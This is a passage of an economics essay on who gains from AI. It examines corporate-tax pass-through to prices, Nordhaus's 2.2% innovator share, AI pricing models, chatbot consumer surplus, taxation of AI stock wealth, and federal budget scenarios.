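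Now suppose she buys an oven that lowers her cost per loaf to $2. Her daily profit is $2,000 if she charges $4 and $2,052 if she charges $3.90, so she now gains by cutting the price, even if no other bakery is competing with her.

Over several years, a tax cut could lower prices indirectly. The prospect of higher after-tax profit might lead someone to open a rival bakery, and the competition would bring prices down. But that depends on the tax cut bringing new investment, and Yagan found that the 2003 dividend tax cut brought none.

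### Corporate taxes and shop prices

*Corporate Taxes and Retail Prices* (Baker, Sun and Yannelis, 2023) measures how corporate taxes affect prices, using the fact that firms often make a product in one state and sell it in another. If Illinois raises its corporate tax, a cereal maker there pays more, but shoppers in Texas have no reason to want more or less cereal. If the cereal's price then changes in Texas, the tax is probably the cause.

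They found that when firms keep 1% more of their profit after tax, their prices fall by 0.24%. If a state cuts its corporate tax rate from 8% to 7%, firms keep 93 cents of each dollar of profit instead of 92, and their prices fall by about 0.26%. A household that spends $10,000 a year on those firms' products saves about $26. By their estimate, consumers may bear more than 40% of the corporate tax. Prices did not change at firms that pay personal income tax instead. This supports the method, since a corporate tax shouldn't affect firms that don't pay it, but it doesn't show what a personal tax cut would do to prices.

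The estimate changed between versions. A draft with the same title, by Baker, Sun and Yannelis (2020), reported a response of 0.17% and put consumers' share at about 31%. It also found larger effects on low-priced items and on products that low-income households buy. That would make price changes matter most to poorer shoppers, but the finding needs confirming because the main figures changed so much.

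Evidence from Germany is similar. *Market Power and the Heterogeneous Pass-through of Corporate Taxes to Consumer Prices* (Dedola, Osbat and Reinelt, 2025) examines 1,058 changes in German towns' business tax rates, which affected 4,754 producers of food and personal care goods between 2013 and 2017. When a producer's tax rate rose by one percentage point, shops in the rest of Germany charged 0.3% more for its products within a year. Prices rose most for products with a large share of their local market.

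Fuest and colleagues found that employees bore about half of such tax rises through lower pay, but Dedola and colleagues found that wages responded only slightly at the producers they studied. Makers of well-known brands may be able to pass a tax on to shoppers, while other firms have to take it out of pay or profit.

These price changes are suspiciously large. If a firm's profit is a tenth of its sales, a one-point tax rise costs it 0.1% of sales, and a 0.3% price rise more than covers that unless many customers leave. The American estimate also implies that the 2017 cut in the federal rate, from 35% to 21%, would lower prices by about 5%, but the same firm would save only 1.4% of its sales in tax. The studies are good evidence that corporate taxes affect prices, but their estimates can't be scaled up to a national tax cut.

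Kennedy and colleagues left price effects out of their division of the gains from the 2017 act. Even a modest fall in prices would slightly benefit everyone who buys cereal, including people who own no shares.

### The estimate that innovators keep 2.2%

People who expect AI's gains to spread through lower prices often cite *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, a 2004 paper by the Yale economist William Nordhaus. The title refers to Joseph Schumpeter, who argued that innovators earn extra profit only until their rivals catch up.

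Suppose an invention lowers the cost of making a product from $100 to $90. If the inventor charges $90.70, the inventor keeps 70 cents of the $10 saving, or 7%, and customers get the rest. As rivals copy the invention, the price gradually falls towards $90 and the inventor's extra profit disappears.

Nordhaus couldn't observe how much of the savings from each invention went to the innovator, so he inferred the share from profit margins and productivity. If innovators kept much of the savings, margins should be higher after productivity has grown quickly. Using data on American nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001, he estimated that innovators at first kept about 7% of each saving. He judged that their extra profit then eroded by about 20% a year.

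If productivity growth lowers costs by 2% a year, innovators gain extra profit worth 0.14% of sales each year and lose a fifth of the extra profit they already had. Their extra profit settles at about 0.7% of sales. Such a small amount is hard to separate from the normal return, so the estimate depends on measuring that return accurately.

Turning the 7% into a lifetime share means comparing what the profit and the saving are worth today. At a discount rate of 9% a year, a saving of $100 every year is worth about $1,111 today. A profit that starts at $7 and shrinks by a fifth each year is worth about $24, or 2.2% of the value of the saving.

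*What a Bargain!* (2004), a post on the free-market economics blog Cafe Hayek, describes the result as society paying $2.20 for every $100 of benefit. It also discusses Nordhaus's suggestion that people innovate on such terms because they are too optimistic about what they will earn.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, has popularized the figure in arguments about technology. His *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) cites Nordhaus for the claim that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value. In an earlier essay on AI, reported by Fortune (2023), he argued that greed would spread the technology, because companies make the most money by lowering prices until everybody can afford the product. He gave cars, radio and mobile phones as examples.

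### Does the average fit AI?

Nordhaus's 2.2% is an average over half a century of innovations such as tractors, plastics, detergents and computers, so a few innovators could have kept a far larger share while most kept almost nothing.

The early years of a big technology may also differ from the average. The economist Gregory Daco told Fortune (2026) that in the late-nineteenth-century railroad boom, as in the 1990s, large firms gained first while smaller ones faced persistent cost pressures.

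The rate at which rivals erode innovators' extra profit, 20% a year, matters as much as the 7% that innovators keep at first. If the rate were only 5% a year, innovators who kept 7% at first would end up with about 4.5% of the value, twice Nordhaus's figure. His data end in 2001, before a few technology companies came to dominate search, online advertising and cloud computing. Profits that last for decades in those markets would have raised the average, but nobody can work out by how much from his estimate.

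Investors in AI seem to expect either that companies will keep more than 2.2% of the value their innovations create, or that this value will be very large. At its offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion. If that is 2.2% of what its innovations will be worth to the world, the total is about $68 trillion, or roughly two years of American output, from one company's products. If the company keeps 20%, the total is about $7.5 trillion. The shares could also be overpriced, in which case Nordhaus's remark about optimism applies to their buyers.

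The remaining 97.8% goes to buyers. Nordhaus counted a dollar off the price of a flight equally whether the passenger was a banker or a cleaner, and people who fly often gained most from cheaper flights. He did not subtract the losses of workers whose skills the new technology made less valuable. So although most workers are buyers too, his result does not show that workers received 97.8% of the gains.

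### Old models get cheaper, new ones may not

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen very fast. Developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of a word. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. The estimated effects of tax cuts on prices are all much smaller.

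Lehr and Restrepo (2025) note in *Price of Intelligence*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, that the computing and energy costs of using AI have risen as companies have built larger and more complex models. A firm that uses AI to sort its email can switch to a cheaper model every year, but a firm that always wants the best available legal research may not see its bill fall, even though the product improves each year.

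Statisticians try to adjust prices for quality. If a model costs the same as last year's but completes twice as many tasks correctly, its price per completed task has halved. In a preliminary draft, *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) argue that official price indexes for AI services miss much of this improvement and so understate how fast prices are falling. Their own trial index suggests that AI will spread widely in the coming years. But they add that large price falls may do little to raise output if firms use AI on tasks that were not limiting it.

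AI developers face the most competition on tasks that older models can already do. Companies can download open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, and run them on rented computers. A developer that charged much more than the cost of computing would lose customers who can use a free model for the same work. A new leading model has few rivals at first, so its developer can charge more.

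Developers' accounts give a rough idea of their markups. Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If all of that had been spent answering customers' requests, its prices would have been about 82% above the cost of answering them. Some of it was spent training new models, so the real markup is probably larger, although Anthropic still made an operating loss after paying for research and staff. Customers of a loss-making developer are getting a good deal for now, partly at the investors' expense. It is unclear whether this will last once investors want their money back.

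### What a single seller would charge

A company with no close rivals does not simply charge as much as it likes, because some customers buy less when the price rises. The standard formula for its most profitable price is Lerner's rule:

(price − running cost) ÷ price = 1 ÷ elasticity of demand

The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If it is 3, the most profitable price is one and a half times the running cost.

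Lehr and Restrepo used an extended version of this rule to work out what an AI company should charge if it also cared about the public, as OpenAI and Anthropic both say they do. They imagined a company that can do the work of any one of 525 American occupations at half of what people cost. The table applies their markups to work that a person used to do for $100 and that costs the AI company $50.

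| What the AI company cares about | Price at first | Price in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | $66 | $75 |
| Profit and the total gain to society | about $57.50 | $60 |
| Profit and avoiding disruption to jobs | above $66 | $75 |
| All of these | about $66.50 for low-paid work, $57.50 for high-paid work | $60 |

The profit-seeking company's price rises over time because an assumed 4% of workers leave the occupation each year. At first the AI competes with everyone who can do the job, but eventually the company is the only seller.

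Each use of the AI saves $50. At a price of $66, the buyer gets $34 of that and the company keeps $16, or 32%. In the long run each gets half. The company's share in both cases is far above the 7% that Nordhaus estimated innovators keep at first. If a company started with 32% and rivals eroded its extra profit by 20% a year, it would keep about 10% of the value over time, or about 21% if they eroded it by 5% a year.

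Buyers would still receive most of the value in both cases, so the argument that AI's gains will spread through prices doesn't depend on Nordhaus's exact number, though it does assume that rivals will appear.

In this model, AI does the job as well as a person, so people who stay in the occupation have to match its price. Their pay drops from $100 to $66 for the same work, and a lower AI price would cut it further. Lehr and Restrepo nevertheless conclude that a company that cares about the public should usually charge less than the most profitable price. In their simulations, AI produces one to four times what people used to produce, so buyers gain much more than the remaining workers lose.

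They also found that protecting low-paid jobs does less for poor households than one might expect. Cashiers are among the lowest-paid workers in the United States, but the average cashier lives in a household at the 42nd percentile of income, because many share a home with someone who earns more. Many of the poorest households have no one working. A high AI price would therefore protect some people who are not poor while leaving many poor people worse off.

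The results depend on convenient assumptions, such as that the AI needs no human help and that displaced workers find other occupations. Restrepo also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though the conclusion that AI companies should give up some profit does not obviously serve those companies' interests.

### When customers gain nothing

In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) describe a worse outcome, in which a single AI company takes almost all of the saving.

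Suppose a company pays call-centre staff $10 for each customer they help, and an AI system can do the work at a running cost of $2. If several developers compete, they will charge close to $2, and the company can afford to charge its own customers less. A developer with no rivals could charge $9.90. The company would still switch, because it saves 10 cents, but its customers would see almost no change in price. The staff would lose their jobs, and the developer would make $7.90 per customer helped, after running costs.

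The developer can't charge $9.90 forever. Once many companies have switched to AI, former call-centre workers compete for other jobs and wages fall. Going back to human staff then becomes cheaper, so the developer has to lower its price a little to keep its customers. Athey and Scott Morton call the highest prices at which firms will still adopt AI the "adoption frontier", and find that a developer with no rivals usually sets its price there.

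Athey and Scott Morton argue that expensive AI may not protect workers, although economists often assume that firms buy fewer machines and hire more people when machines are expensive. Once a company has rebuilt its work around AI, they argue, a somewhat higher fee will not lead it to rehire anyone, but it will raise the prices of what the company sells. They call this "double harm" because displaced workers lose pay when AI arrives and then face higher prices when the fee goes up.

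An AI developer can charge a fixed fee for access as well as a fee for each use. The fixed fee makes it harder for small firms to enter the market, which leaves customers with fewer products to choose from. If the government caps one fee, the developer can raise the other.

Athey and Scott Morton's model assumes that all the fees leave the country, which fits Portugal better than the United States. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are American, and their profits add to American income. But Athey and Scott Morton think the model is also useful where the profits stay in the country but aren't widely shared. A former call-centre worker who owns no shares is in much the same position whether the developer is in California or abroad.

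Open-weight models are the best protection against this outcome, and Athey and Scott Morton point to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as evidence that rivals can follow quickly. But if one company controlled the chips, the data or the apps through which people reach AI, the saving would go to that company even if model developers competed with each other. Chip makers' current profits suggest that some of the saving already goes to them.

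Athey and Scott Morton also quote a later paper, from 2021, in which Nordhaus expected capital to receive nearly all the income from advanced AI while the "crumbs left for labor" kept growing. They reply that this growth helps workers only if the things capital produces are cheap.

### What chatbots are worth to the people who use them

Some of the gain from AI reaches people directly, through chatbots that are free or cheap to subscribe to. Little of this gain appears in GDP, which counts what people pay. Economists measure it as consumer surplus, the value buyers get from a product beyond its price.

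Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American adults whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for various sums of money. The smallest sum a person would accept measures what the chatbots are worth to her beyond any subscription fee, since she would also stop paying the fee.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user, per month | $98 | $124.50 |
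| Median value per user, per month | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| American adults using the tools | 98 million | 115 million |
| Total value per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracking page, *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the total value at $183 billion in July 2026. The total has risen since March because there are more users; the value per user fell slightly.

The median user's gain was about $137 a year in March 2026. The average was about eleven times as large, because a minority of people would demand very large sums to give up the tools. If all 115 million users had valued the tools at the median, the total would have been about $16 billion a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the most frequent users value the tools most, and that people who use them at work also value them more highly.

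Workplace users may want AI partly because their colleagues have it. If everyone on a sales team writes proposals with a chatbot, each member would ask for a lot of money to give it up alone, for fear of falling behind. The team might lose much less if everyone gave it up together. Adding up the amounts each person would ask for therefore counts that fear as a benefit of AI.

People also tend to ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it. In a personal blog post, *What AI is actually worth*, stevenc81 argues that the Stanford total is five to ten times too high, partly because people behave differently when real money is involved. That would leave $17 billion to $34 billion a year. The post is a weak source, but the gap between the average and the median is a good reason to treat the total with care.

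Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes Collis and Brynjolfsson's estimate of $97 billion of consumer surplus in the United States in 2024, against about $7 billion of American revenue at four big AI companies. Revenue has since grown much faster than the surplus. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $108 billion at an annual rate. That includes sales to businesses and to other countries, so it is not directly comparable with the $183 billion. Still, the surplus has probably shrunk relative to revenue.

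Much of AI's value at work is saved time. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, value the working time that AI now saves at $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP, based on what it would cost to pay people for those hours. In developing countries, nearly all of that value comes from a small group of professionals, while in rich countries it is more widely spread. In Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish survey, most users put the saved time into other tasks and their pay did not change, so their employers benefited, and perhaps their employers' customers did too.

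### From a cheaper model to a household budget

People who don't use AI much themselves have to gain through lower prices for ordinary products. At a car insurer, for example, much of the gain can fail to reach customers.

Suppose a car insurer spends $10 of every $100 in premiums on staff who process claims, and AI can do this work for a fee of $4. The insurer saves $6. If competition makes it pass on two thirds of that, premiums fall by 4%. A household that spends $50,000 a year, 3% of it on car insurance, then saves $60 a year.

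If the price of AI then halves, the insurer's fee drops from $4 to $2 and the household saves about $20 more. Free AI would raise that extra saving to only about $40. Once AI does the work, the fee is a small part of the premium, and most of the rest pays for things like car repairs and hospital bills. A 99% fall in the price of AI would therefore lower the price of insurance by far less than 99%.

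Housing is the largest item in most household budgets, taking about a third of the average American household's spending and a larger share of a poor household's. AI can draw plans and fill in permit applications, but rent also pays for materials, building crews, and land in places where people want to live. Drawing plans faster doesn't lower the price of an apartment if the city has few building sites. If AI makes some residents rich, they may bid up the price of existing homes.

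Childcare and haircuts raise a different problem, which the economists William Baumol and William Bowen described in 1966. A haircut takes about as long as it did sixty years ago, while factories produce far more per hour of work. Barbers' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere or too few people would cut hair, so haircuts become more expensive relative to televisions.

Athey and Scott Morton think AI may interrupt this pattern, because it pushes people out of other work. If former call-centre staff look for jobs as carers, carers' wages may fall, making care cheaper. Parents would then pay less for a nursery, but its staff would earn less.

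The following budget shows how these differences add up. The price changes are invented, and assume that AI is doing well.

| Spending | Amount per year | Change in price | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | $17,000 | none | $0 |
| Childcare, haircuts, repairs and similar services | $8,000 | none | $0 |
| Food, fuel, cars and other goods | $17,000 | down 3% | $510 |
| Insurance, legal advice, software and entertainment | $8,000 | down 15% | $1,200 |
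| Total | $50,000 | down 3.4% | $1,710 |

That saving is more than three times the average raise of $500 that Auerbach calculated the 2017 tax act would bring, and it goes to retired and unemployed people as well as employees. Poorer households would save less. A family that spends $25,000, half of it on housing, might spend $6,500 on goods and $2,000 on office-based services, and would save about $495, or 2%.

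### When pay falls more than prices

Whether a worker gains depends on her pay as well as on prices. In the example, someone who earns and spends $50,000 breaks even if her pay falls by 3.4%. If AI takes over claims processing and her pay falls by 10%, she loses $5,000 in pay but saves $1,710 on the things she used to buy, so she is $3,290 worse off.

The gains go to people whose income did not fall. A plumber who earns $50,000 is $1,710 better off, and so is a pensioner who spends the same amount. The insurer's shareholders gain whatever part of the saving the insurer did not pass on, and the AI developer's shareholders gain whatever the developer charged above its costs.

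Workers as a group can still gain even if some of them lose pay. If everyone earned $50,000 and some people took a 10% pay cut while the rest kept their pay, the group would gain overall as long as fewer than about a third took the cut. With the 34% pay cut in Lehr and Restrepo's example, the limit would be about one worker in ten.

But the plumber's saving on insurance does not replace the claims processor's lost wages. She shares in the gain only if she finds work that pays nearly as well as her old job, or if someone who gained from the cheaper insurance gives her part of the money.

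## Taxes, public budgets and who pays

The government is the most likely source of help for the claims processor, since it can tax people who gained from AI and spend the money on people who lost by it. Tax cuts for high earners leave less money for this, and somebody eventually has to make up the difference. AI doesn't start by reducing government revenue, and it may increase it. But most of the gains so far are in share values, which governments tax late and sometimes not at all.

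### Who gains once the bill arrives

Suppose Congress cuts taxes by $9,100 for one household and by $100 for each of nine others. All ten are better off at first, but the government has $10,000 less. If it later collects $1,000 from each household to make up the difference, the nine end up $900 worse off and the tenth $8,100 better off. A study that ends before the government collects that money overstates what ordinary households gain.

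The 2017 corporate tax cut gives a similar result. In Risch's division of the projected gains, a household in the bottom half got $222 a year, including its share of the owners' gains. The rate cut cost $130.5 billion, or $1,044 per household, so a bottom-half household that paid an equal share would be $822 worse off. A household between the 50th and 90th percentiles would be $213 worse off. Taxes on the extra pay would cover about a tenth of the cost.

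Elmendorf, Furman and colleagues (2008), in *Distributional Effects of the 2001 and 2003 Tax Cuts*, made this calculation in detail for the Bush tax cuts. They estimated how making the cuts permanent would affect households at each income level, under two assumptions about how households pay for them. In the first, every household pays the same amount, $2,243 a year. They think this is close to an across-the-board spending cut, since poorer households get more from benefit programmes and richer ones may get more from public works. In the second, every household pays 2.7% of its income, which is closer to a mix of spending cuts and progressive tax increases.

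The table gives the average yearly gain or loss per household. The last column also allows for people working more or taking more of their pay in cash when tax rates fall.

| Households by income | Before anyone pays | All pay the same amount | All pay the same share of income | Same amount, with changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | +$81 | −$2,162 | −$241 | −$1,369 |
| Second fifth | +$653 | −$1,590 | −$184 | −$701 |
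| Middle fifth | +$1,160 | −$1,083 | −$393 | −$166 |
| Fourth fifth | +$2,445 | +$202 | −$209 | +$1,308 |
| Richest fifth | +$9,672 | +$7,429 | +$1,450 | +$9,043 |
| Richest 1% | +$99,816 | +$97,573 | +$46,065 | +$107,910 |
| Share of all households that gain | 75% | 22% | 17% | 34% |

Paying in proportion to income is much easier on the poor, but the average household in each of the bottom four fifths still loses a little. Even in the richest fifth, only 16% of households gain, compared with 68% of the richest 1%.

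For the last column, Elmendorf and colleagues assumed that lower rates lead everyone to report 3% more income. This corresponds roughly to an elasticity of taxable income of 0.4, the top of the range in most recent research. The tax on the extra income covers about a third of the cost of the tax cuts. But people gain less from extra earnings than their pay suggests. Suppose a worker's tax rate falls from 30% to 24%, and she works more to earn another $4,000. She takes home $3,040 of it. At the old rate she would have kept $2,800, and she chose not to do the extra work. She therefore valued the free time she gave up at somewhere between the two amounts, and is about $120 better off.

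These results depend on who pays. If Congress cut only spending that nobody valued, the first column would be right. Politicians have promised for decades to find such spending, without much success. If Congress raised taxes only on the rich, ordinary households would keep their gains. Congress did something like this in 2013, when it returned the top rate to 39.6% but kept most of the lower rates.

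Until then the government had borrowed the money. Elmendorf and colleagues report that tax cuts initially financed by borrowing usually reduce output in the long run, because the borrowing uses up savings that could have paid for private investment.

### What governments collect from AI wealth

AI developers pay their staff partly in shares, and the law taxes those shares as pay. It treats a founder's shares quite differently.

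Suppose an employee and a founder of the same Californian company each become $10 million richer in one year. The employee's gain comes from restricted shares that become hers. Their value counts as salary, so she owes the federal government 37% of most of it. She also owes California up to 13.3%, the state's rate on income above $1 million according to Capitol Weekly, a news site on state politics. Her total bill is about $5 million. With ordinary stock options, she would owe the tax when she used them to buy shares, so she would have some choice over the year.

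The founder has held his shares since the company was worth almost nothing, and this year they rose by $10 million. He owes no tax on that rise until he sells, when federal taxes of 23.8% and California's 13.3% would come to about $3.7 million. He can instead borrow against the shares and keep them until he dies. His heirs would then owe income tax only on any rise in value after his death, though his estate may owe estate tax. At the combined rate of 37.1%, an Anthropic co-founder in California who sold a $20 billion stake would owe about $7.4 billion.

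Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) assume in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that delaying tax and leaving assets to heirs reduce the effective tax rate on capital gains to about 9% for the richest fifth of households. Those households pay 25.9% of their income in federal tax overall. Dynan and colleagues also cite an estimate that California's billionaires paid 0.2% of their wealth a year in state income tax from 2023 to 2025.

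Companies owe 21% federal tax on their profit, but the 2025 tax law lets them deduct the full cost of most equipment, and of research done in the United States, in the year they spend the money. A cloud company that makes $10 billion before buying $8 billion of servers would owe tax on the remaining $2 billion, which comes to $420 million. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would owe $1.76 billion in the first year. It pays more later, when it has no deduction left for those servers, but a company that buys more every year can keep postponing the tax.

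Developers that make losses owe little or no profit tax, and they can deduct many of those losses from later profits. Stock pay adds to their deductions, because a company can usually deduct the amount its employees are taxed on. If all $232 billion of Anthropic's staff holdings became taxable pay at the offer price, the staff would owe about $86 billion in federal income tax. Anthropic's deductions could then cut its tax on future profits by up to $49 billion, leaving the government with about $37 billion.

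AI can also reduce what the government collects. Suppose an insurer replaces a claims processor earning $50,000 with an AI service costing $20,000, from a developer that makes no profit. If she is single, the federal government loses about $11,500 a year in payroll and income tax. The insurer owes about $7,100 on its extra profit, so the government is about $4,400 worse off while she is out of work, not counting any benefits it pays her. If she finds a new job at $40,000, the government is about $4,400 better off than before AI replaced her.

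### What AI has brought in so far

Federal figures do not separate AI-related tax revenue from other revenue. In the first eight months of fiscal year 2026, income and payroll tax payments not withheld by employers rose by $75 billion, or 9%, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for May 2026* (2026). These payments include tax on investment gains, so some of the rise probably came from gains on AI shares.

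Corporate tax receipts, by contrast, fell by 28% in the first half of the fiscal year. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for March 2026* (2026) attributes this partly to the larger investment deductions. Over nine months the fall was $86 billion, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), which is more than the whole rise in the other payments, though the periods differ by a month. Rainey's *Budget Deficit Tops $400 Billion in First Month of New Fiscal Year* (2026) reports that in October, the first month of the new fiscal year, total revenue was $36 billion lower than a year earlier and the deficit was $409 billion. If AI is bringing the federal government a windfall, other changes are hiding it in these totals.

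Tax revenue from AI is much easier to see in California, where many technology workers live. *California Economy and Taxes* (2026), from the state legislature's budget advisers at the Legislative Analyst's Office, estimates that stock pay at ten big technology companies now brings the state about $14 billion a year, or 13% of the income tax that employers withhold. The share was about 10% in 2025, according to the Californian news organisation CalMatters (2026).

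Those figures do not include Anthropic, whose stock market listing brought California about $1 billion in tax in November. At the top state rate, that corresponds to about $7.5 billion of pay, or 3% of the staff's holdings. Most of the tax is therefore still to come if the share price holds. The federal government collects more than California does on the same stock pay. Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to sell $80 billion of shares to help pay for AI computing, but nearly 40% of the money was to cover tax on employees' stock awards, according to the technology news site The Information.

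Some of California's revenue from AI stock gains has already gone to people who own no AI shares. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Stock Gains Boost California Revenue by $11 Billion* (2025), the rise in AI stocks had added about $11 billion to the state's revenue by November 2025, and the state constitution required nearly all of that to go to public schools and reserves. Schools benefited because Californians had adopted the rule long before the boom.

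The schools also depend on the boom continuing. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026) projects state deficits even with the extra money, starting at $2 billion in 2027–28 and growing much larger afterwards. If share prices crashed during 2027, yearly deficits would exceed $30 billion, and the state would almost certainly have to cut services or raise taxes within a couple of years.

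### Four scenarios for the federal budget

Dynan and colleagues consider what AI might do to the federal budget over thirty years if Congress changed nothing. They start from the Congressional Budget Office's projections, in which federal debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175%. They then add faster growth in total factor productivity, the output that businesses get from a given amount of labour and capital. They give no probabilities for their four scenarios and leave out the possibility that AI changes little.

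| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Output after 30 years | Workers in jobs | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | 16% higher | No change | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136% of GDP |
| Inequality grows | 0.5 points | 16% higher | No change | The richest fifth | 126% of GDP |
| Jobs vanish and new ones appear | 0.5 points | 16% higher | 2% fewer | The richest fifth | 126% of GDP |
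| Owners gain and jobs vanish for good | 1 point | 35% higher | 6% fewer | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 126% of GDP |

Debt is 39 percentage points lower than projected if everyone gains and 49 points lower in the other three cases, but it is above today's level in all four cases.

When everyone gains, only about 2 of the 39 points come from higher revenue relative to GDP. About 30 come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy. Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise with prices, not wages, so retirees fall behind workers. Fewer people qualify for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. Dynan and colleagues warn that much of the improvement may not happen, because Congress has usually kept revenue and most kinds of spending steady relative to GDP. If it did so again, people would keep their public services but the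 debt would fall by much less.

Inequality improves the budget further because the richest fifth pay 25.9% of their income in federal tax, compared with 20.6% for all households. In the scenario where jobs disappear but new ones emerge, Dynan and colleagues assume that other workers make up the lost labour, perhaps by working longer hours. They don't estimate the cost of extra benefits for people without work, so the debt figure for that scenario is probably too low.

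When owners take all the gains, AI adds twice as much to yearly productivity growth as when inequality grows, but the debt ends up no lower because the government taxes capital lightly. The Congressional Budget Office puts the tax on new equipment that earns just enough to be worth buying at about 6%. Dynan and colleagues estimate a rate of 28% on profit above that level and on income from existing assets. They assume that AI's extra capital income is split evenly between the two categories and, after allowing for tax evasion, arrive at an average rate of 15%. If more of AI's profit were above that level, the government would collect more. If the same income were split between capital and well-paid workers in the richest fifth, debt would be 94 points lower than projected, and below today's level.

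They suggest larger responses for greater disruption. If everyone gains, Congress might only need to let benefits and services keep pace with the economy. If inequality grows, Congress could pay for preschool, care for older people or public transport, or extend health insurance subsidies and housing assistance for people on low incomes.

Unemployment insurance usually replaces about half of a laid-off worker's former pay, up to a cap, for 26 weeks, which may be too short for someone who has to train for a new occupation. Wage insurance would help workers whose new jobs pay less than their old ones. A federal programme for workers displaced by trade, which stopped taking new applicants in 2022, offered those aged 50 or over half of the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years. A claims processor who went from $50,000 to $40,000 would get $5,000 a year. Researchers found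 that eligibility substantially raised employment and earnings in the short run. It would be hard to establish that AI in particular had cost someone their job, so Dynan and colleagues suggest that Congress might cover laid-off workers more broadly. They also report that training has a mixed record but works better when it prepares people for industries that are hiring.

If jobs disappear permanently, Congress could subsidise private jobs, hire people to care for children and the elderly, or let workers retire earlier. It could also pay everyone a universal basic income. At $15,000 a person, that would cost more than $5 trillion a year, nearly as much as all current federal spending other than defence and interest.

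Waiting for clearer evidence would make it easier to design the right programme, but by then the owners who had received most of the gains would have more political power to resist change. Dynan and colleagues therefore suggest starting small programmes now, or passing laws that take effect automatically if unemployment or capital's share of income rises above a set level.

### Taxing capital or owning it

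Higher taxes on capital would raise the most revenue if owners took most of the gains from AI. Workers would benefit only if Congress spent the money on them or cut their taxes. The main objection is that people would save and invest less, or invest abroad. Yagan found that cutting the dividend tax did not increase investment in a group of mostly mature companies, which suggests that a moderate tax rise might do little harm to investment at such companies. The Korean evidence suggests that young companies that need outside investors are more sensitive to the tax.

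Even a higher capital gains tax would not affect a founder who never sells his shares. Ending the rule that erases his taxable gain at death would eventually reach that gain, and a wealth tax would reach it sooner. Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman backed a California proposal to take 5% of billionaires' wealth over five years, or $1 billion from a $20 billion stake. Some billionaires would leave the state, but Saez, Zucman and a colleague estimated that a permanent wealth tax would still raise substantial revenue. It is unclear whether the Constitution allows a federal wealth tax.

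Public ownership would make people shareholders whether or not they had jobs. Under Bernie Sanders's proposal for a public fund holding half the shares of big AI companies, the Anthropic stake alone would have been worth about $750 billion at the offer price, or about $2,200 for each American. If the fund paid out 4% of that a year, each person would get about $88 annually. Dynan and colleagues note that companies work hard to avoid tax but have a strong incentive to make money for their shareholders, and that a later Congress might find it harder to sell a fund than to cut a tax rate. But the public would share the losses if AI shares fell, and politicians might use the stake to steer companies or favour friends. Investors would also put less money into new companies if they expected to give up half of them.

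AI offers workers more through public budgets than a cut in top tax rates does. The Bush tax cuts began by costing $2,243 per household, while AI adds to the income that governments can tax. If AI raised output by 1%, or about $320 billion a year, and all of the gain went to owners, a 15% tax would bring in about $48 billion, or a little under $400 per household. Congress would still have to decide whether to spend that money on workers. In the late 1990s, a technology boom in the stock market helped produce federal budget surpluses, and Congress responded in 2001 with the first of the Bush tax cuts.
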